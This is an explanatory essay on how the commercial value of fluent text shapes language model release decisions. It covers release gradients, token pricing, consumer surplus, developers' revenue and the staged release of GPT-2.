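# How the commercial value of fluent text shapes decisions to release language models

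## What a language model sells and how it can be released

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money from this writing through subscriptions, charges based on the quantity of text, licences and advertising. Once a company has trained a model, it has to make release decisions: who may use the model, from what date and in what form, how the product will behave, and how much to publish about it. These decisions affect the company's income and what it can do later if people use the model to cause harm.

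### How a model writes

Training starts with a very large collection of text, which software splits into tokens (whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks). In pre-training, the first stage, a network of connected nodes predicts each next token from the ones before it. GovTech Singapore's *Tokens*, a page of government training notes, describes this as learning the statistical relationships between tokens. After a wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. When training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. The model writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text so far, and repeating.

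A model that has only been pre-trained will continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. So developers train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes one of the main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer.

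Neither training a model to predict text nor training it on human ratings guarantees that its output is true. Prediction favours likely continuations, which can be false. Human raters can see at once whether an answer reads well, but may need an hour to check whether it is correct. For mathematics and code, developers can also use a program to check results and reward the model for correct ones, but most prose has no such checker.

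Language models could write fluently before they could do many other tasks well, and the fluent text sold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, leading systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams or write working software from a simple prompt. By early 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI. The same report still listed highly reliable writing without false statements among the things that most experts thought the systems could not do. Many kinds of writing are useful despite such errors, because someone who asks for a draft email or a summary of their own notes can correct the mistakes and still save time.

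### Tokens, computing and the product around the model

The token is also the unit of sale. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a token as roughly three-quarters of an English word. Developers usually charge more for the tokens a model produces than for those a customer sends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a November 2026 model, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, a 750-word answer, or about 1,000 tokens, costs the customer about four cents. It can cost more because many models now work through a problem in tokens that the customer never sees, and OpenAI bills these as output.

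The developer also pays for the computing used in inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers. A popular chatbot needs more chips as it gains users, whereas an extra copy of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing.

Customers reach a model through a website or app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the developer's computers and get text back. The weights stay with the developer either way. Users also interact with more than the model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) separates the model (data, code and weights) from the product on top of it, which can include an interface, content filters, usage records and standing instructions known as system prompts. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a product. A developer that hosts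 the product can change a filter or an instruction without retraining the model.

### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides model release into six levels, whereas public debate often treats models as either open or closed. The levels are based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, and the paper treats both misuse and a few firms holding all the power as serious dangers.

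The fully closed system is at one end. Nobody outside the organisation can use it, and the organisation may keep its existence secret. DeepMind announced its Gopher model but gave outsiders no access. The next option is staged release, in which the developer opens access in steps and studies the effects in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. With hosted access, people type into an interface while the model runs on the developer's servers, as with ChatGPT. API access gives outsiders more room to test the model and build on it, and OpenAI first offered GPT-3 that way. With downloadable access, the developer releases the weights but may hold back other parts, such as the training data. A fully open release includes everything. One of Solaiman's examples is BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the BigScience project.

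Staging differs from the other levels in this list because it describes an order in time, and any of the others can serve as a stage. For example, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted release. Gating, the vetting of applicants before they get access, can also apply at different levels. It works better for hosted models, where the developer can cancel an account, than for downloadable ones, whose files researchers can pass to one another.

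A single developer can also release different models in different ways. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes a family of three models. The developer publishes the weights of the smallest, which has 5 billion parameters (individual weights), offers the 10-billion model under licence and by API, and makes the 27-billion model available only by licence or waitlist. The card presents this as control in proportion to capability, but it is also consistent with a commercial strategy of giving away samples and selling the best products.

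Published weights are of little use to people who cannot run them. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish release from access, and divide access into resourcing (computing power and cost), technical usability, and utility, which includes the languages a model handles well. They give figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta published. Loading it at reduced numerical precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at about $25,000 each. Running it at full precision with its longest inputs takes twelve, or about $300,000 before servers and electricity. In early 2025, however, a customer with no such hardware could use the same model through a hosting company for $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. For most people a hosted service with a good interface is more accessible than a free download, so companies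 can sell access to a model even when its weights are free.

Computing power limits hosted access as well. In June 2026, Anthropic gave customers who paid by the token full access to Fable 5 immediately, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Subscribers on flat monthly plans were to have it for two weeks, then pay extra until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again. Anthropic said it did this because it expected demand to be high and hard to predict. The split also fits the company's financial incentives, since heavy use brings in revenue on a metered plan but mostly adds cost on a flat one.

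### What each form can earn and what a developer can take back

| Form of access | What the developer can charge for | What it can take back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | No access to the model; it can earn from its own products and from work the model does in-house | Everything, barring theft or a leak |
| Staged | Whatever the current stage allows | Stages still to come; for earlier ones, whatever their form allows |
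| Hosted | Subscriptions, usage credits, advertising | Single accounts, features or the whole model, but not text that users already have |
| API | Tokens, extra speed, fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) | Keys, usage allowances or the whole model, but not text that customers already have |
| Downloadable weights | Licences for some uses, support, and hosting in competition with other hosts | Official downloads and future updates, but no existing copy |
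| Fully open | Support and hosting, where rivals can offer the same and can also study or rebuild the model | The same as for downloadable weights; published data and code stay out too |

The right-hand column changes most sharply where weights become downloadable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) marks that point on its gradient with a red break. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer that hosts its model can do after launch: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a user or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these with a downloaded copy, and whoever holds the copy can remove the safety training and pass the result on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards just by fine-tuning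 it. A licence still formally binds users, but, as Solaiman points out, a developer that cannot see how people use its model will struggle to enforce one.

A company can withdraw a hosted model from all its users within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received an order barring all foreign nationals from the model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was calling Fable 5 from a script about once a minute, and his log shows a normal reply at 9:57pm and an error message at 9:59pm (Willison, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

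For a customer, the same episode is an argument for downloadable weights. A business that runs its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes, whatever the developer or a government decides. Hosting also gives the developer less control than the table suggests, because a rival can use the text it sells to train another model. Training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 such outputs.

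While a developer keeps a model's weights, it can both charge for each use and intervene, so it is hard to tell why it keeps them. Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had mostly been released more openly, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. The greater risk of the more powerful models could explain that pattern, but so could their greater commercial value.

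In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) combines the two motives in one formula. A laboratory chooses the form of release that maximises U = π − χJ. Here π is its profit under that form, J is the expected harm over time (with later harm counting for less), and χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory itself bears, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. If χ is close to zero, the choice depends almost entirely on profit. As χ rises, the laboratory has more reason to give up profit to keep the power to withdraw a model, provided that withdrawal would reduce harm. A planner acting for society would count all of J, as well as public benefits that bring the laboratory no profit. The planner would also subtract a separate one-time penalty for copies that nobody can recall, which the laboratory's formula omits.

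Commey also questions how much withholding a model achieves, since it delays only those who have no other route to a similar one. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may find another route sooner than a small security team would, in which case restriction holds back defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to stop. Restriction may still be the better policy, Commey adds, because open release also brings in opportunists who would never have found another route.

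### Five decisions in one launch

Releasing a model means deciding the form of access, the date, the audience, how the product behaves, and what to publish. Anthropic made all five decisions in its June 2026 launch. It sold access through subscriptions and an API and did not release the weights. It offered one underlying model as two products for different audiences. Any paying customer could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers at the same price per token. Anthropic repeated the split with the next version, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September.

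Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely and "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Separate programs screened each request and sent anything that looked like cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation to an older, weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company acknowledged that some of the requests were harmless. The earlier release therefore meant a worse product for some customers. Anthropic justified the distillation screen by the danger of rivals releasing similar abilities without safeguards, but the screen also protects the company from competitors.

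Anthropic published a system card, the developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. System cards grew out of earlier documents that described datasets and models separately, and OpenAI used one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. They seldom cover the decision to release the model. Solaiman and colleagues found that developers rarely if ever share how they make that decision, so outsiders mostly have to infer how money influenced it from prices, dates and terms of access.

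## What human-like text is worth and how developers charge for it

People pay for a language model's text when it saves them more time than it takes to check and correct. Economists have measured the time saved and estimated how much of its value users keep because they pay little or nothing for the text.

### Time saved at work

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports one of the first experiments on how a chatbot affects writing at work. Noy and Zhang, two MIT economists, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and paid extra for good work. They introduced a random half to ChatGPT. People with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and independent evaluators rated their work 18% higher, according to MIT News. The differences between workers also shrank. Two weeks later, people in the ChatGPT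 group were twice as likely as the others to report using it in their real jobs, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023).

For someone who earns $40 an hour and would normally spend half an hour on a memo, a 40% time saving would be 12 minutes, or $8 of working time, while the tokens for the memo cost a few cents.

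The experiment is now dated, since participants used a 2023 model. Their assignments were short and required no inside knowledge, such as a customer's preferences, although some participants said the tasks resembled things they had written at work. A memo that depends on last week's meeting takes longer to explain to a chatbot, and a mistake in it takes longer to find. The employer also gains only if the worker does something useful with the 12 minutes saved.

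*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team that included economists from OpenAI and Harvard, sorted ChatGPT messages by purpose. Writing was the most common use at work, accounting for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, according to a passage that National Review quotes. About two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied, for example by editing, criticising or translating it. Among managers, 52% of work messages concerned writing, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of the same research.

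A developer can sell editing with a model that is too unreliable to write a report alone, because people who paste in a draft already know the facts in it.

Only 4.2% of the messages in the study concerned computer programming. This figure is weak evidence of where developers' revenue comes from, because the study covered ChatGPT's consumer plans. It left out companies that pay for a model through an API and programmers whose coding tools send requests in the background.

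### How much of the value users keep

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Someone who would pay $30 for a $20 subscription has a surplus of $10. A person on a free plan keeps the whole value as surplus, and none of it appears in the developer's accounts.

Researchers estimate the surplus by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* uses surveys that offer US adults a sum such as $10, $100 or $200 to go without ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and every similar tool for one month. Anyone who gives up a tool also stops paying for it, so the answers already account for the price.

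In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) found that the average user valued generative AI at $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. They estimated that the number of adult users in the United States rose from 98 million to 115 million over the same period. Multiplying the average valuation by 12 months and the number of users gives a yearly surplus of about $115 billion for the first survey and $172 billion for the second. The Stanford lab's latest figure, for July 2026, is $183 billion, as the number of users had grown since March while the average valuation had fallen slightly.

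Developers have earned far less from generative AI than its users have gained. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that US consumers gained $97 billion in 2024 beyond what they paid. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together took in roughly $7 billion from generative AI in the US that year, about a fourteenth as much.

The surplus is larger than what developers could realistically charge. People tend to ask more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it. The surveys also recruit people through Prolific, a website that pays participants, and its members may use AI more than other people do. The researchers' quotas for age, gender and ethnicity would not correct for that. The question also covers every use of the tools, so the answers don't show the value of writing alone.

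The valuations also vary widely between users. The average in March 2026 was $124.50, but the median was $11.40, so half of the users would have given up every chatbot for a month for $11.40 or less. ChatGPT's first paid plan cost $20 a month. For many people on free plans, that is more than the tool is worth, while a few heavy users would pay many times the price. A developer that charges everyone the same amount misses out on revenue from both groups, which gives it a reason to offer several ways to pay.

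### Four ways of charging

Businesses that build on a model through its API mostly pay by the token. The developer has to keep the weights private for this to work, because a customer with a copy could run the model on its own chips or buy the same text from whichever hosting company charged least. The developer earns more when customers use more tokens, so it benefits from long tasks. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview published before the company sold shares to the public, describes customers using more agents for more steps, with more tokens per task. An agent is a model that carries out a job through many actions, such as opening files and running programs, with little supervision.

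Customers watch the total bill, however, so a developer cannot just make its models wordier. Anthropic claims in its prospectus for investors that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If each task brings in 40% less, customers have to run about 1.7 times as many tasks for the developer to earn the same amount. The developer is counting on customers to hand over more work once it is cheaper.

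Token revenue can also disappear quickly. The Morningstar interview describes it as repeatable but "not necessarily contractual", whereas the developer has signed contracts for computing years ahead. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) drew attention to this mismatch, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. A developer with such commitments needs a model that customers will still prefer next quarter.

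With a subscription, an individual or an employer pays a fixed monthly fee. The developer must then withhold something from free users, such as the strongest model, a higher usage limit or a new feature. Heavy use raises the developer's costs but not the fee, so the developer profits most from subscribers who use the service lightly but value it enough to renew. Usage limits contain the cost of heavier users, and Rijo notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists changes to those limits among the possible problems for business customers.

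Free plans serve as marketing within the same scheme. Anthropic records the computing that free users consume as a sales and marketing expense, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese financial news article on why the company seems not to care about ordinary users. Total sales and marketing expenses were $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026, which also covers staff, advertising and fees to sales partners. According to the prospectus, free access is largely meant to make people aware of Claude and build a habit of using it outside companies. In the article's interpretation, developers who try the model on their own will later persuade their employers to buy it.

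A larger company may instead pay for a licence to put the model into its own products or resell it to its customers. Microsoft took such a licence for GPT-3 in 2020. A licence is worth little if anyone can download the same model free for the same purpose, so the developer has to withhold the weights or release them on terms that reserve some commercial uses. The developer also has to please a few buyers, who will care about stable versions, early access and what their competitors get.

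Sales through cloud companies create a similar dependence, although the end customer usually pays for usage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers. These sales made up about 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 48% in the first half of 2026, according to the same Chinese article. Amazon and Google also release models that compete with Claude, so Anthropic depends on rivals for some of these sales.

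Advertising brings in money from people who would never subscribe, because advertisers pay for users' attention. The developer has to control the interface where the text appears, since a business that receives text through an API can leave out the advertisements, as can anyone who runs downloaded weights. Advertising income grows with the number of users and how often they visit, which favours wide free access and a model that is cheap to run. Advertising may also affect what the answers look like.

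OpenAI, which has a very large consumer audience, told Fortune that its advertising was "scaling rapidly" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Anthropic's prospectus never mentions advertising as a business, according to Rijo, and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* states that the company is not building an advertising network. An analyst quoted by MediaPost considers Claude uncompetitive as a consumer product, so Anthropic would have a smaller audience than OpenAI to sell to advertisers.

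### The margin on an answer

A simple formula puts metered sales and subscriptions together:

M = T(p − c) + (Nf − Uc)

M is the developer's margin over some period, before it pays for staff and for training new models. T is the number of tokens it sells at a per-token price p, and c is the cost of the computing needed to produce one token. N is the number of subscribers, f is the fee each pays, and U is the total number of tokens they use. Licence fees and advertising add to M, and the tokens that free users consume reduce it. For simplicity, the formula ignores the difference in price between input and output tokens.

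Developers do not usually publish c, their cost of generating text, so suppose that it is $5 per million tokens. A developer that sells a million tokens for $40 keeps $35. A subscriber who pays $20 a month covers the cost of 4 million tokens, which is about 3,000 answers of 1,000 words, or 100 answers a day, more than almost anyone would read. A coding agent can easily use more than that, because it works for hours on text that no person looks at. A flat fee therefore suits people who want help with prose, but a developer with many agent users needs to charge by usage or set strict limits.

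On the same assumption, a free user who asks for ten 1,000-word answers a day costs the developer $2 a month. Unless advertising brings in at least that much, the developer has to treat the loss as the cost of finding future subscribers.

Real accounts allow only a rough check of the formula. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The difference is about $6.8 billion, or 40% of revenue. The $10 billion presumably includes training new models, which the formula leaves out, so the margin on answers alone would be higher. After its other running costs, Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

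Under long-term computing contracts, c depends on whether the developer has spare chips. If chips it has already paid for are idle, one more answer costs it almost nothing, so it has a reason to admit more users or cut prices. When all the chips are in use, every free or flat-rate user takes capacity from a customer who would pay by the token. Anthropic's limits on subscribers at the launch of Fable 5 fit this second case.

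### The price of a thousand words

A 1,000-word answer takes about 1,333 tokens. In 2020, a dollar bought about 17,000 tokens from GPT-3, according to the blog post *AI Is Getting Cheaper — Fast* (2026), so the answer would have cost nearly eight cents. In early 2026, output cost $14 per million tokens from GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's leading model, and $0.40 from the small GPT-5 nano, according to the website Live in the Future. Anthropic listed Fable 5.2 at $40 per million tokens in November.

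| Model | Price per million output tokens | Price of a 1,000-word answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, 2020 | about $59 | 7.8 cents |
| GPT-5.2, early 2026 | $14 | 1.9 cents |
| GPT-5 nano, early 2026 | $0.40 | 0.05 cents |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | $40 | 5.3 cents |

These prices exclude the customer's question and any tokens the model uses to reason before answering. If Fable 5.2 used 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens, the answer would cost about 25 cents, three times as much as GPT-3's.

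The price of a page from one of the best models has changed fairly little in six years, but the price of a page that is merely fluent has fallen sharply. GPT-5 nano costs about a 150th of what GPT-3 did, and Live in the Future reports that it beats GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, on every published benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). A company that offered only GPT-3's level of writing today could charge almost nothing for it.

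*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over about three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions in January 2025 at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

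How fast costs fall depends on the skill and on how new it is. Costs fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on game puzzles and 16 to 19 on mathematics. The cost of matching a given score fell by 66% a quarter when a model first reached it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium while it is the only one with a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If the 66% rate held for a full quarter, a developer selling at the going price would then be charging about a third of its launch price, and would need another model to keep earning the premium.

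Other researchers' estimates differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5 to 10 times a year. It also cites Cottier and colleagues, whose figures range from 10 to 1,000 times a year depending on the level, and Erol and colleagues, who found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.23-fold fall on another. All these estimates show prices falling, but the 13-fold figure is an average over particular tests, and Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact.

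None of Epoch's five benchmarks measures the quality of prose. A multiple-choice question has a right answer, so researchers can find the cheapest model that gives it. They have no such test for a tactful letter, and the price of good writing may have fallen faster or more slowly than the price of correct answers.

Two commenters on the Epoch article raised further doubts. Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users rather than a drop in cost. A reader named Mira argued that the cost of finished work includes retries, checks and the person who signs it off, and that this total probably falls much more slowly. Her objection matters a great deal for prose, where checking can cost far more than the tokens. If an editor on $40 an hour spends ten minutes checking a 1,000-word answer, the check costs $6.67.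 If the tokens cost five cents, making them free would save less than 1% of the total. A more accurate model that halved the checking time would save more than $3. Customers who count their staff's time therefore have good reason to pay for the best model even when cheap ones write fluently.

### Where the revenue came from in late 2026

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini describes. This was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Annualised revenue projects income from a shorter period over a full year. OpenAI would not tell Fortune how it calculates the figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as a mix of income from active subscriptions and a yearly projection from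 recent usage. Landymore also reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter.

Anthropic has had to publish more because it sold shares to the public in November. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Revenue in the third quarter alone was slightly higher than in the whole first half. Multiplying the third-quarter figure by four gives about $67 billion a year, although OpenAI's annualised figure was calculated differently.

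Neither company has published how much of its revenue comes from prose and how much from code and agents. Anthropic does separate usage charges from subscriptions. In the first half of 2026, usage charges came to $13.1 billion and subscriptions to $3.2 billion, according to 华尔街见闻. This 80% to 20% split is only a loose guide to what customers were buying, because subscribers can use Claude to write code, and a company that pays by the token may be running a customer-service bot that produces only prose.

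In the third quarter of 2026, users on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, spent an average of less than $75 a month on letters, summaries and other office work. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month.

Code and agents probably bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. The figures it gives investors support this, although no published figures prove it. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year before. The calculation leaves out individual subscribers, who pay a fixed fee however much they use the product. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 in a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. A team of programmers using agents can spend that much fairly easily, whereas a company paying a few cents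 per email would need to generate millions of emails.

OpenAI probably depends more on prose. In 2025 its consumers mostly wanted writing, information and practical advice, and both its subscriptions and its advertising depend on them. That may be changing, since the company said its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026. The same Wall Street Journal report attributed the flat revenue at least partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2. Forlini cites one early tester who did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. One tester is weak evidence, but programmers can compare two models on the same job and move their spending within days.

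Writing and agent work are also becoming harder to separate. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in January 2026, and claims in its prospectus that people adopted it faster than Claude Code at the same stage. In September the company began merging Cowork with the Claude chat application, so that a user can go from a question to a multi-step task in one conversation. Someone who asks Cowork for a quarterly report gets a few pages of prose, but most of the tokens used may have gone into opening spreadsheets and checking figures.

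## From the staged release of GPT-2 to paid access to GPT-3

OpenAI had no product to sell when it announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. AI researchers usually put their trained models online for anyone to download, and OpenAI surprised many of them by releasing only the smallest version. By the end of 2020, it was charging for access to GPT-3, a much larger successor, and had licensed that model to Microsoft, but it was not offering the weights for download. OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as one reason for withholding each model. Critics suspected that it withheld GPT-2 for publicity and GPT-3 for income.

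### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued them as a news story, with an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but that it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI expected such models to lead to writing assistants and better chatbots, but also to fake news, spam and abusive posts.

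On 14 February, OpenAI released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (given as 117 million in the announcement). It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use large models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It expected some researchers to reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion.

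In May, OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters and began to call its policy "staged release". It had not promised in February to publish the remaining versions. OpenAI wrote that the new version carried more risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the largest, and that many others could already train something similar. It also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish, and how strong the demand was for beneficial uses. It gave the two larger versions to selected partners to study.

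OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, half the size of the full model, in August. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and four research organisations had agreed to study the model. Its staff had found no attempts at malicious use, but had seen people build tools for completing code, correcting grammar and answering medical questions, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason not to.

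Neither happened, and in November OpenAI published the weights of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and there was still no strong evidence of misuse. The weights would also help researchers build software to detect GPT-2's text. Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

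### The evidence behind each step

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 partly by monitoring online discussion. It found some talk of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is weak evidence of safety, as OpenAI acknowledged when it wrote that it could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI could not see what people did with the weights after downloading them, and a competent propagandist would have had no reason to discuss their work in public.

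Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked some of the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the result depends on human selection as well as the model. The researchers also asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2 on a 10-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

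OpenAI cited the last, small increase of 0.19 as a reason to release the full model. The comparison is a fair way to judge how much extra harm the full model could do once the 774-million-parameter version was public. But a developer that compares each model only with its last release can end up releasing, in small steps, a model it would never have released all at once. OpenAI had written in August that the Cornell findings made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

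A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from white supremacists, Marxists, jihadist Islamists and anarchists, and got models that could write propaganda for each. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. On a website with a million human posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 posts a day as artificial, compared with 100 at an error rate of 0.01%.

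OpenAI still cited the detection results as a reason for release, because detectors were more accurate and robust when trained on a larger model's text. It also published its detector, although this would help people who wanted to evade it.

Much of the evidence showed that misuse was possible, while the case for release rested on the absence of known incidents and on what other groups had already published. A senior OpenAI employee admitted in an interview that the spread of similar models had contributed to the November decision. The interview is one of 42 that Shevlane used to reconstruct the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis.

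### Students, rivals and free computing

A staged release delays misuse only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model first. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Howard estimated that renting the chips to train a copy within a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, and expected a successful replication to take at least a couple of months.

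In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a similar model trained on news articles. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team held back the largest version, as OpenAI had, but sent it to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, checked applicants by searching their names on Google.

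In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He told Shevlane that the project took about 200 hours and that he had never worked with this kind of model. His copy turned out to be much worse than the original, and he decided not to release it. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a copy in August. It generally tested slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million version. In September the software company Salesforce released a model with 1.6 billion parameters that gave users more control over the style and subject of the text. Neither the Brown students nor the Salesforce researchers consulted OpenAI's policy team first.

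All these projects trained their models on Google's cloud service, and much of the computing was free. Leahy estimated that his was worth about $43,000. The Brown students used $500,000 worth, though Gokaslan said that they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could have trained one model for under $10,000. Google was competing with the chip maker Nvidia, and for a while GPT-2 was much easier to train on Google's chips. Each paper that used those chips made other researchers more likely to write code for them. Gokaslan recalled that Google's team was happy to help but wanted a quiet release, without headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

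Nvidia responded to similar incentives. In August 2019 it published code for training GPT-2-like models on its chips. It also trained one such model with 8.3 billion parameters but did not release the weights, a decision an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Publishing the code helps Nvidia sell chips even if customers have to train the model themselves. These companies made no money from GPT-2's text, but their commercial interests helped undermine OpenAI's attempt to delay the model's release.

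Other companies cooperated with the staged release. Hugging Face promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did, and the Israeli company AI21 kept to OpenAI's schedule although it did not think GPT-2 was dangerous enough to need a staged release. Shevlane judges the approach a partial success that delayed malicious users by about four to seven months.

### The dispute over withholding GPT-2

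Many academics who worked on language thought OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to get attention. According to Howard, they considered the model nothing special and saw no other reason to keep it secret. They had some technical grounds, since GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had already published. One researcher joked on Twitter that because GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a test using Wikipedia articles by 0.8 points, it was "dangerous now". A laboratory that calls its own model dangerous also publicizes the model's abilities, and university researchers already felt that companies took too much of the credit in their field.

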